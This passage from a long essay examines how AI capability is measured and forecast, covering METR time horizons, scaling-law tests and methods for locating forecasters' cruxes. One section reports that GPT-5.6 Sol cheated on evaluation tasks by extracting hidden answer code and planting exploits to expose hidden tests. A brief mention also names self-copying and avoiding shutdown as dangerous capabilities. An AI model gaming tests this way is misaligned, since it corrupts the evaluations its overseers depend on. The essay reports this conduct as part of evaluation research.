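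Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most such jumps came from the scoring. Over 92% of the emergent abilities they found in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. When they instead counted the wrong tokens in GPT-3's arithmetic answers, the improvement was smooth.

This explains the shape of the curve, but useful ability can still arrive suddenly, because a sum with one wrong digit is useless to an accountant. For estimating remaining capability, the dispute mainly shows that a score near zero is a poor guide to how far away success is, since the version in the table that scores 1.8% is only two steps before the one that scores 37%.

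Task scores can't always be predicted from loss, even when loss falls smoothly. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed published attempts and found that task performance followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski and colleagues, 2025) reported more success. With the ratio of tokens to parameters held fixed, a power law predicted accuracy directly from the training budget. This worked better than predicting loss first and then converting it to accuracy, which adds a second source of error. *DataDecide* (Magnusson and colleagues, 2025) addressed an easier problem, choosing the better of two training data sets. Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly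 identified which data set would be better at a billion parameters about 80% of the time.

Small models therefore seem to be a decent guide to which choice is better, and sometimes to how the next larger model will perform. But nobody can translate the 0.16 to 0.23 nats between Chinchilla's loss and its estimated floor into specific abilities a better model would have. Reinforcement learning makes this even harder, because it can raise a model's success on tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

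### Nine points or a tripling

On METR's tasks, a capped and an uncapped measure showed different rates of progress. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 66%, 70% and 75%, and their 50% time horizons were 94 minutes, about 140 minutes and 289 minutes. In seven months of 2025, the capped score rose by about nine points while the uncapped horizon tripled.

The spacing of the tasks explains most of this. METR's tasks take people from one second to 30 hours, a range of almost 17 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly over those doublings, each doubling would contain about 6% of them. A model that gained nine points would then have moved up one and a half doublings in task length, or 2.8-fold.

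Critics suspect that METR built the exponential trend into the test. METR staff agree that the trend comes from scores rising at a steady rate on tasks whose lengths span a logarithmic range, and they say they chose the wide range on purpose. The precise curve fitted to each model hardly affects the trend. METR had to show that models do worse on tasks that take people longer, and its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that human time strongly predicts success. This result wasn't guaranteed, since human time was only weakly related to AI success when METR tried the method on questions about videos.

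METR staff also argue for a logarithmic scale because a more complex job usually consists of several simpler ones, so each step up in complexity multiplies the time it takes. A doubled horizon also need not feel like doubled capability, because the user steps in half as often but has to sort out a longer and more complicated piece of work each time. One staff member guessed that doubling the horizon might make people only 1.2 times as fast on tasks well beyond it.

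This is a good defence of human time as a yardstick. It also means that the chart doesn't directly measure the practical value of AI, since a doubling may be worth 20%.

### Is every doubling the same size?

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that we can't tell whether AI is improving exponentially or stalling without a scale on which each extra unit stands for the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius stands for the same amount of warming. He thinks no such scale exists for AI capability. Most measures can rank models, but the distances between their scores may mean very little.

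Nguyen and Fithian tested part of this on METR's data. They estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 AI systems and compared it with the time people need to complete the task. Difficulty rises fairly evenly with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises, which is why horizons lengthened so easily in that range. Nobody knows what the relationship looks like beyond 30 hours. Another flat or steep stretch could change the slope of METR's trend even if the models kept improving at the same rate.

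Another of their results supports the steady-growth view. They estimated each system's ability without converting it into time, on a scale where each extra unit multiplies the odds of success on a given task by the same factor. Once rescaled, these abilities matched METR's horizons almost exactly. The regular growth is therefore not just an effect of measuring in hours, though Lewis could fairly ask why multiplying the odds by the same factor should always count as the same gain in capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a similar statistical method, so its agreement with METR's trend does little to answer him.

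The choice of measure can even change whether the trend looks exponential. The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines an AI's horizon as the task length up to which it is more reliable than the people METR timed. Those people also succeed less often on longer tasks, with an estimated success rate of 22% at 16 hours. GPT-5's horizon is 2.3 hours by METR's definition and 4.5 hours by this one. Over the period the post covers, METR's horizons doubled every 6.8 months and the human-relative ones every 1.9 months. A curve that reaches infinity at a finite date fits the human-relative horizons far better than an exponential does, while an exponential fits METR's own horizons slightly better.

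Success rates fall with task length for both people and AI. If the AI's rate falls no faster, the AI stays ahead at every length and its human-relative horizon is infinite. According to the post, Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly reached that point, although it still failed half of all five-hour tasks. The AI Futures Project also defines horizons by comparison with people, so its forecasts and METR's trend may partly concern different quantities. METR puts little weight on its human success rates because the people it timed had weak incentives to finish long tasks. If stronger incentives would have improved their results, the human-relative horizons are too long.

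### Where the long tasks run out

The newest models pose a more basic problem, because METR's January 2026 suite has few long tasks and most of those have no measured human time. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of tasks across the whole suite rely on an expert's estimate of their length because valid timings were missing. METR estimates that 80% of these expert estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, and that 80% of single timed attempts are within a factor of three. Errors of this size matter most for the longest tasks. The tasks listed as longest will tend to be those whose length was overestimated, which inflates the horizon of any model that completes them.

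METR's March 2026 analysis shows how far the result for Claude Opus 4.6 moves under other reasonable choices.

| Choice | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 12 hours | about 70 minutes |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours | over 2 hours |
| Correct for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Use private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes | about 50 minutes |
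| Private tasks, corrected for errors in human times | 5 hours 20 minutes | 61 minutes |

The second row is odd because the model's results improve but its horizon gets shorter. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, which makes METR's curve fall more gently. A gentler curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, and there are hardly any very long tasks to correct this. Removing the easy failures makes the curve steeper again, which shortens the horizon.

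All these estimates are inside METR's published confidence interval, and METR is very unsure how much to correct for errors in human times. The correction could be anywhere from nothing to 60%. But these errors made little difference to 50% horizons before Opus 4.5. A correction that shortens only the latest horizons would remove part of the recent speed-up, so measurements near the test's upper limit currently favour the acceleration view.

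In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally, but it persuaded her that her January forecasts were much too conservative. Her median forecast for the end of 2026 had been 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

METR's November suite has longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. According to the report, horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. If a work week means 40 hours, progress has reached the top of Cotra's range, and at the same rate models would complete tasks that take a person a working month in about spring 2027. These figures are third-hand, though, and the full title of the update by Kinniment and colleagues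 describes the capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

### GPT-5.6 Sol's three horizons

Longer tasks don't help if a model finds a way round them. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it planted exploits in its interim submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The horizon depends on what METR does with these attempts:

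- If they count as failures, which is METR's usual rule, the horizon is 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40.
- If METR discards them, it is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data at all.
- If they count as successes, it is over 270 hours.

The first and last values are more than four and a half doublings apart. That is 13 months of progress at METR's fastest estimated rate and over two and a half years at its original one.

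None of the three rules is obviously correct. A model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, in which case counting the attempt as a failure understates its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model for a different skill, finding holes in a test. METR regards none of the numbers as a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend in capabilities. That is reasonable for a safety assessment, but a forecaster can't use that judgment as evidence that the trend continued.

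### Eight successes in ten

Many people care more about the 80% horizon, since a tool that fails half the time is of limited use. METR calculates it from the same fitted curve:

80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1/β)

It is therefore very sensitive to β, the steepness of the curve. For Opus 4.6 it is about a tenth of the 50% horizon.

Jonas Moss claimed in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. He distinguishes success on a task of average difficulty for its length from success on a random task of that length. Suppose a model nearly always completes a one-hour task of average difficulty, but can't do a quarter of one-hour tasks. Its success rate is well above 80% on the average task, but only about 75% on tasks picked at random. At the 50% mark, the unusually easy and unusually hard tasks balance out, so both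 definitions give the same horizon.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss's model gives an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on typical tasks and less than one minute on random ones, while METR's estimate is 15 minutes. He argues that the horizon for random tasks is the one that matters in practice. Using it would make his forecast dates for a one-month horizon at 80% reliability 11 to 20 months later, depending on the trend.

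METR's staff and Barry agreed that random tasks are the right standard but denied that METR had used typical tasks instead. METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task, so the hard tasks have already flattened it. Moss conceded that METR had not measured typical tasks, but he doubted that its figure exactly matched the one for random tasks either. Barry's Bayesian model, which also uses random tasks, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. Barry suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in the estimated human times for real differences in difficulty, which would make the tasks look far more varied than they are.

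Nguyen and Fithian's later work supports METR on this point. Their main model also averages over the spread in difficulty, and for the strongest AI systems its success curves are nearly the same as those of a simple logistic model much like METR's. A tenfold overstatement should have produced a clear gap between the two sets of curves. An error of a factor of two in either direction is still quite possible.

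### Tests and real work

Naam makes a related complaint based on real research work. He estimates that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons inferred from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR measures how long tasks take generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. Even after a tenfold adjustment, the benchmark horizon for OpenAI would be about three times as long as Naam's estimate.

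His claim that real-world progress is slow depends on the threshold. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, between March and October, agents' success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight. Putting METR's type of curve through the middle of these two ranges gives a rough estimate for each month:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
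|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, within the range of METR's longer-run estimates, but the 80% horizon hardly grew. By Naam's rule of thumb, five points on the Epoch index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. OpenAI's internal version of the index has been rising by 16.4 points a year, so the 80% horizon would have been expected to grow almost fourfold over those seven months. The 80% estimates are shaky because they extend the curve far below the two ranges, but they suggest that agents are learning to do longer tasks much faster than they are becoming reliable on short ones.

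OpenAI's success rates can also understate progress. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian press account, reports the company's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they now delegate harder tasks, the success rate could stay flat while capability rises, so a flat rate would not by itself show that capability is levelling off.

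### Price and judgment

Neither a benchmark score nor a horizon includes the cost of a success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. If an attempt cost $20 in March and 23% succeeded, a success cost $87. At a 46% success rate it would cost $43, but only if the cost of an attempt had not risen. OpenAI doesn't report the cost of a success. It does report that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices, 62% more than in September. Longer runs or repeated attempts may explain some of the higher success rate.

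Leaving out cost favours the steady-growth and acceleration views, because horizons can keep rising while costs rise faster, as Ord fears. It also hides evidence against him, because a chart of the longest horizon won't show it if next year's model does the same tasks for a tenth of the price.

The measures also leave out much of the work that is hard to grade. Evaluators prefer tasks that a computer can check. These tasks also suit reinforcement learning, so the tests largely cover what models have practised most. Infobae reports that METR, which found faster progress at Anthropic, warned that the index behind this finding covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

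OpenAI's figures show that agents' success rates varied widely by task. Agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs, 35% of attempts to launch them and 25% of attempts to write code for running models. All three are technical jobs, so a single horizon averages over very unequal skills even within programming. Staff told OpenAI that the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra still came mostly from people, who were better than the models at choosing which ones to pursue.

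Measures that leave out judgment hide the kind of limit that the levelling-off view predicts. This omission favours the acceleration view most, because AI can't keep speeding up research if humans still have to choose the experiments. METR's November tasks begin to test judgment, but the count of useful AI-designed evaluations, which Newsroom America put at zero, is an all-or-nothing score, like the one on 20-token answers. A zero on such a score can mean that models are far from success or close to it. Grading the designs for partial merit over several generations of models would help to show which is true.

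## How to find what a disagreement rests on

Two forecasters can accept the same measurements and still give dates decades apart, because a date for any milestone depends on a string of assumptions. They can find out which assumptions matter by exchanging them:

1. They fix one outcome that somebody could measure, along with its conditions, such as whether governments might slow development down.
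2. Each writes the forecast as a chain. Inputs such as money, chips and researchers produce effective compute, effective compute produces capability, and a certain level of capability counts as the milestone.
3. They take one forecaster's chain, replace a single link with the other's version, and recalculate the date.
4. They note how many years of the gap have closed, then exchange the next link.

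Once the forecasters have exchanged every link in their chains, their dates should match. If they don't, at least one forecaster is relying on something outside the chain. Lifland's run of the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model gave a median of late 2030, but his own forecast was mid-2032. He added the extra year and a half mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and for data shortages that it leaves out, so an opponent would not find the adjustment by exchanging parameters with him.

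Medians can also exaggerate a disagreement. Lifland put a 10% chance on a date before mid-2027 and another 10% on a date after 2085, so he hardly rules out what most of his critics expect. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025), a regular survey of AI experts and forecasters, found that disagreement between experts made up only about half of the variation in their forecasts. The other half was each expert's own uncertainty, which would remain even if the experts settled every dispute.

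### Why the order of exchange matters

Suppose Ana and Ben forecast when AI will automate a certain job. In their simple model, the wait in years is

M / (g × k)

where g is the number of tenfold increases in effective compute per year, k is the number of times the time horizon doubles with each of those increases, and M is the number of doublings still needed.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold increases in effective compute per year (g) | 1 | 0.5 |
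| Horizon doublings per tenfold increase (k) | 3 | 2 |
| Doublings still needed (M) | 6 | 9 |
| Years to the milestone | 2 | 9 |

If Ana adopts Ben's g first, her wait rises from two years to four, so the growth of effective compute seems to explain two of the seven years between them. If she adopts his M and k first, her wait rises to 4.5 years, and halving g then adds another 4.5.

| Order of exchange | Years due to g | Years due to k | Years due to M |
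|---|---|---|---|
| g, then k, then M | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| M, then k, then g | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Average of all six orders | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Game theorists call the average in the last row the Shapley value. It gives every order equal weight, and the shares always add up to the whole gap. Three links require eight runs of the model, one for each combination of Ana's and Ben's assumptions, and ten links require 1,024. The average doesn't show how strongly the links interact, so it helps to give the range too, which for g is 2 to 4.5 years.

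Because this model only multiplies and divides, Ana and Ben could avoid the problem by comparing ratios. Replacing Ana's g with Ben's doubles the wait, and replacing her k or M with his lengthens it by half each time, whatever order they make the changes in. Comparing ratios doesn't work for models with feedback, such as those in which AI speeds up its own development.

The AI Futures Project compared two of its models component by component. With median settings, the model behind *AI 2027* predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the December 2025 model predicted one in December 2031. About two of the five years came from the newer model's lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before full automation. New parameter values, slower projected growth in compute and staff, and the inclusion of experiment compute each added about one year. The group gives a single figure for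 each change, but applying the changes in a different order might divide the five years differently. The gap also depends on the older model's assumption that time horizons grow superexponentially. With exponential growth, that model predicted September 2028, which reduces the gap to three and a quarter years.

### How many years depend on d

The parameter d in the AI Futures model shows how much one assumption can matter. It sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier or harder. A critic of the model ran it with different values of d and kept the other settings the same.

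| Other settings | Change in d | Superintelligence before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.92 to 1 | July 2034 | after 2045 |
| Set by hand for a 2027 scenario | 0.85 to 1 | December 2027 | November 2034 |

The first change delays superintelligence by more than ten years and the second by almost seven. The second change moves d further but has a smaller effect because the other settings in that scenario already make progress fast.

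The direct effect of d on the time horizon is probably smaller than these delays. Suppose a milestone is 18 doublings away, the next doubling takes four months, and effective compute grows steadily. Reaching the milestone takes 72 months if d is 1 and 39 months if d is 0.92, a difference of less than three years. Much of the rest of the delay presumably comes from other parts of the model. If AI automates coding later, it also starts speeding up research later, and more of the remaining work falls in years when compute may be growing more slowly.

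Kokotajlo tried a similar exchange on his own forecast. Replacing the superexponential trend with a plain exponential moved his date for automated coding from 2029 to 2034. When he also shortened the current doubling time to about four months, the date became 2030. The shorter doubling time therefore moved the date four years earlier under the exponential trend, but it could not have moved it that far under the superexponential trend, because automated coding would then have arrived in 2025, the year he was writing.

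He also doubted that he should leave the other links unchanged. A forecaster who changes the shape of the trend may need to reconsider what a given horizon means, and therefore how long a horizon is needed to automate coding. Swapping one number at a time can produce combinations that neither forecaster would defend.

### What 2050 and 2028 refer to

Part of an apparent dispute can disappear once forecasters agree on which outcome they are forecasting. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task, but 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, the second milestone should follow soon after the first. The 69-year gap suggests that respondents reacted more to the wording than to the meaning.

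The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI) among the experts on its panel. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 2047. Kokotajlo's estimates from August 2026 point to automated coding in spring 2028. His date is 22 years earlier than the experts', but the two forecasts concern different events under different conditions, so they do not necessarily contradict each other.

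| | Forecasting Research Institute | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | AI can replace an AI company's entire coding staff |
| Condition | The milestone comes before 2100 | Development goes as fast as is technically feasible |
| Median | 2050 | spring 2028 (Kokotajlo) |

Under the panel's definition, AGI must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour, and more than half of the panel must believe that it exists.

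The gap is larger than it looks because the panel's date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that only an 80% chance, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, and since the conditional probability is 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, the unconditional median falls in the late 2050s. This calculation treats the panel's medians as one person's forecast, which is only roughly right. Kokotajlo's date assumes no deliberate slowdown, so it would also move later without that condition, but he doesn't say by how much.

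The choice of milestone explains more or less of the gap between Kokotajlo's forecast and the panel's depending on whose view of progress one uses. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement from November 2025, gives 2030 as Kokotajlo's median for "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything people can do. That is only about a year after his date for automated coding at the time, because he expects automated coding to lead quickly to AGI. The panel's median expert expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, some 20 years before AGI. Such an AI would still fall well short of replacing a coding staff, so the survey doesn't show when the panel expects automated coding. But if the panel expects it in the 2030s, the choice of milestone explains much of the gap on the panel's view and almost none on Kokotajlo's. Even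 if they agreed on definitions, they would therefore still disagree about how much progress will accelerate.

### Looking for cruxes together

Some forecasters have tried to find their cruxes by working with people who disagree with them. An important question isn't necessarily a crux. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute, a forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 3% whether or not a cyberattack kills or injures at least a hundred people before 2030. Her opponents would learn nothing about why they disagree with her by finding out whether the attack happened.

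*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes an eight-week project from 2023 on the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100, so it bears on theories of scaling only indirectly. Of the 22 participants, half were sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and half were experts worried about AI. They looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would most change their forecasts. During the project, the sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried experts' fell from 25% to 20%, partly for reasons unrelated to the discussions.

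One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would discover dangerous AI capabilities, such as the ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%. Progress in many other AI capabilities did not seem to be a strong crux.

Good cruxes are hard to find partly because the chance that an answer will narrow a disagreement can be offset by the chance that it will widen it. Suppose Ana gives an 80% chance that AI will automate coding by 2030, and Ben gives 20%. Both think there is an even chance that developers will introduce a major new training method in 2027. If they do, Ana will move to 85% and Ben to 35%. If they don't, Ana will move to 75% and Ben to 5%. The gap of 60 points would shrink to 50 or grow to 70, so on average it would stay at 60.

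If both sides give the same probabilities to a question's possible answers, learning the answer cannot shrink the gap between their forecasts on average. This is because each side's present forecast is already the average of the forecasts it expects to hold after learning the answer. A particular answer may still shrink the gap a lot, but the two sides can expect to converge only if they also disagree about how likely each answer is.

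This makes the outcome of a July 2025 workshop discouraging. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will transform the world within a decade, while *AI as Normal Technology* predicts gradual change like that from electricity. According to Asterisk, one author from each spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and found none. In the joint statement that followed, both camps agreed that AI might beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Neither would have been very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They did not estimate how much of their disagreement the answer to any question would resolve. But where they expect the same things before 2029, they have little reason to think that those events will bring their views closer.

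Conditional questions can avoid this problem by asking people to assume the same event. In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) gave eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters several hypothetical conditions and asked them to predict how much AI progress would accelerate under each, and with what effects on society. If answers still differ when everyone assumes the same capability, the disagreement must be about what follows from that capability.

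Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, measured this kind of split for economic forecasts. They attribute most of the disagreement between experts to different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less to beliefs about how fast AI will progress. Most of the disagreement would therefore remain even if the experts fully agreed about scaling.

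### Theory, inputs, measurement and priors

Once two people have found the link their disagreement rests on, the next step depends on what kind of disagreement it is. The dispute over d is about theory. Two people can expect the same chips, budgets and staff and still disagree about how much effective compute the next ten doublings will need. Better forecasts of those inputs would not settle the dispute, and neither would METR's existing data, since curves of several shapes fit it about equally well.

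Disagreements about inputs are usually easier to settle. When the AI Futures Project lowered its projections for compute and staff, its date for a superhuman coder moved by about a year, and this required no change in anyone's view of the effects of compute. Company accounts and chip deliveries will show within a few years whether the lower projections were right.

The two camps in the Asterisk statement disagree about how well benchmark scores measure practical usefulness. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (*AI as Normal Technology*) don't think that superhuman scores on programming benchmarks would mean AI could start replacing software engineers. Kokotajlo and his colleagues agree that the gap between scores and practical use is important, but they think it is smaller. A bet on how much paid programming work AI completes without help would test this disagreement better than a bet on next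 year's benchmark scores, because both sides might predict the same scores.

Prior beliefs seem the hardest to change. In the 2023 project, the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species had driven others to extinction. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the remaining gap. Their capability forecasts were also close, with median probabilities of 90% and 88% that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant areas by 2100. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

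## How to test the rival theories

People with very different prior beliefs can still agree on how strongly a new measurement favours one theory of scaling over another if proponents of each theory write down in advance how probable their theory makes each possible result. The measurement favours the theory that made the observed result more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, gives the strength of the evidence.

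### Five doublings or three

Suppose one theory predicts that time horizons will double five times in the next two years, and another predicts three. Each forecast is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one doubling, which allows for lucky and unlucky years. Horizons then double 4.6 times. That is 0.4 standard deviations from the first prediction and 1.6 from the second, so the likelihood ratio is

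e^((1.6² − 0.4²)/2) = e^1.2 ≈ 3.3

The evidence favours the first theory by 3.3 to 1. Someone who gave the theories even odds should now put 77% on the first. Someone who thought the first theory a tenth as likely as the second should now think it about a third as likely. After four independent results of this strength, including this one, that sceptic would favour the first theory by 12 to 1.

This assumes that the doublings can be counted exactly. If the count has an error of its own, with a standard deviation of 0.8, each theory's variance rises from 1 to 1.64 and the ratio falls to

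e^(2.4/(2 × 1.64)) ≈ 2.1

An error of 0.8 is realistic. Lee reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which is 3.7 doublings wide and corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.95 doublings.

Testing more AI models reduces only the errors that differ from model to model. If the errors are independent, averaging four models halves the error to 0.4 and the ratio recovers to 2.8. But if the error comes from wrong human times for the longest tasks, every strong model's result shifts in the same direction, and the ratio stays near 2.1 however many models METR tests. More models from the same two years also can't show whether those years were lucky. Most of METR's longest tasks rely on estimated times, so forecasters might learn more from paying people to do a few dozen of them than from testing another ten models.

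A forecast also has to include its uncertainty. Suppose a third forecaster expects five doublings with a standard deviation of three. Her best guess is as good as the first theory's, but she assigned 4.6 only about a third as much probability because she spread her forecast over everything from no progress to more than ten doublings. She scores only slightly better than the theory that predicted three. Many published predictions, including Ord's "appreciable" slowdown from 2027, can't be scored because they give neither a number nor a range.

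### Fitting on small models, checking on large ones

Researchers can test scaling laws without waiting years. In a hold-out test, they fit each law to small or early models and score its predictions for larger or later models left out of the fit.

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, ran such a test on models that predict how a robot's movements will change what its cameras see. They fitted four laws to models of 22 million to 2 billion parameters and used them to predict the errors of models with 4 and 8 billion. One was an ordinary power law with a floor. Another let the exponent change steadily with compute C:

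L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

The third was the broken power law, and the fourth a more general formula from *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026).

| Law | Miss on real robot data (thousandths) | Miss on simulated data (thousandths) | Fitted floor, simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 2.0 | 3.7 | 0.075 |
| Changing exponent | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.171 |
| Broken power law | 1.0 | 1.8 | about 0.17 |
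| Unified law | 1.4 | 5.7 | not given |

The choice of law strongly affects the forecast of remaining improvement. With the published constants, the first two laws differ by only about 5% on simulated data at the largest training budget. With a thousand times more compute, the power law predicts that error would fall by another 29%, while the more accurate law predicts a fall of only 7%. Zholus and colleagues conclude that their models are close to saturation. They then changed the last stage of training so that models predicted ten steps ahead instead of two, partly on sharper images, and the fitted error floor fell. The test therefore supports levelling off for one training recipe, but also shows that a better recipe can lower the floor.

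The winning law probably looks a little more accurate than it is, because Zholus and colleagues used the same large models to choose it and to score it. With four candidates, one may come first partly by luck, and only a new, larger model could confirm the choice. The test also gives a reason to discount results from a law's own designers. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* reports an accurate extrapolation to scales ten times larger, but its law did worst in this test on simulated data.

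For language models, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, compared the Chinchilla law with a more complicated law called Farseer and with their own proposal:

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

When k = 1, this is the Chinchilla law. For any other k, the benefit of more data depends on model size. The researchers fitted all three laws to a grid of small training runs, then used them to predict the results of three runs with about ten times the compute of the largest run in the grid.

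| Law | Average miss within the fitted range | Average miss on the three large runs |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.81% | 5.17% |
| Farseer | 1.66% | 3.98% |
| Skaling | 0.33% | 0.70% |

Chinchilla was twice as accurate as Farseer within the range but less accurate beyond it. Its 5% error amounts to 0.1 nats on a loss of about 2 nats, more than the 0.05 to 0.07 nats gained from a tenfold increase in compute at Chinchilla's scale. Skaling's large lead may not last, since it is based on only three runs. On a second data set, with seven large runs, all three laws missed by 2.3% to 2.5%, although Skaling had again been the most accurate within the range.

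Predictions made before the large models exist are more convincing, because nobody can choose a law to suit the results. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to small particle-physics models, then trained five more models with up to 113 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The law's predictions were off by at most 0.66%. This is good evidence that a scaling law can hold over two orders of magnitude if the training recipe stays the same. At recent growth rates of 4- to 5-fold a year, a forecast for the end of 2030 has to cover about two and a half orders of magnitude, and developers will certainly change the recipe.

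A more flexible scaling law doesn't reliably forecast better. Krajewski and colleagues used a plain power law and a broken one to predict benchmark accuracy for models with up to 6.7 times the compute of those in the fit. Both laws' predictions were within three percentage points on average. The plain law was slightly more accurate, and it was usually steadier when they moved the cut-off between fitted and held-out runs.

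When two laws finish this close, *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) offers a way to judge the ranking by fitting both laws to random resamples of the training runs and counting how often each one better predicts the held-out runs. After 200 repeats, a law that won 190 times has a real lead on those runs, while one that won 110 times has very little.

Even a successful hold-out test may give little information about the floor. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) estimated the same law repeatedly from separate samples of 128 small runs. The estimates agreed well near the data, but their floors varied greatly.

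### What information criteria leave out

Researchers who can't afford large held-out models often choose a law with an information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra constants. A common version for small samples is

AICc = n × ln(RSS/n) + 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

where n is the number of data points, k the number of fitted constants and RSS the sum of squared errors. The lowest value wins. With seven points, the penalty is 7 for a law with two constants and 28 for one with four, so the longer law has to fit much better to be chosen.

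This guards against fitting noise, but it estimates only how well a law would predict new data from the range already covered. The formula does not depend on how far ahead the forecast reaches.

Großmann, Grunert and Runge (2026), in *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science*, applied this criterion to models that predict how metals respond to light. They trained the models on seven data sets of 2,500 to 160,000 materials. Using the criterion, they selected a broken power law whose exponent rises from 0.15–0.18 to about 0.4, with the break between roughly 27,000 and 52,000 materials. Someone with only the four smallest data sets, which stop at 20,000 materials, would have had no reason to choose a broken law and would have badly underestimated the gains from more data.

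### Changing one thing at a time

A scaling law can also predict well without showing what causes the gains. Natural experiments in compute are rare and hard to interpret, so the clearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers change one input and hold the others fixed.

Videau and colleagues varied the amount of data for their smallest models and the model size for their shortest runs. This took five to ten times less compute than training the whole grid, and their law still predicted the large runs to within about 1.5%. When fitted to the same runs, the Chinchilla law's error on the three large runs grew from 5% to nearly 15%. They also found that increasing size and data together lowers the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects, so an experiment that scales only one can underestimate the gain from scaling both.

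Scaling the model without adding data can also produce a false ceiling, which researchers might blame on the method. If the amount of data stays fixed, the loss predicted by the Chinchilla law levels off at E + B/D^b instead of at E. For the 300 billion tokens used to train Gopher, that is 1.693 + 0.221 = 1.914 nats. An infinitely large model trained on that text would barely beat Chinchilla, which reached 1.921 with 70 billion parameters and more data.

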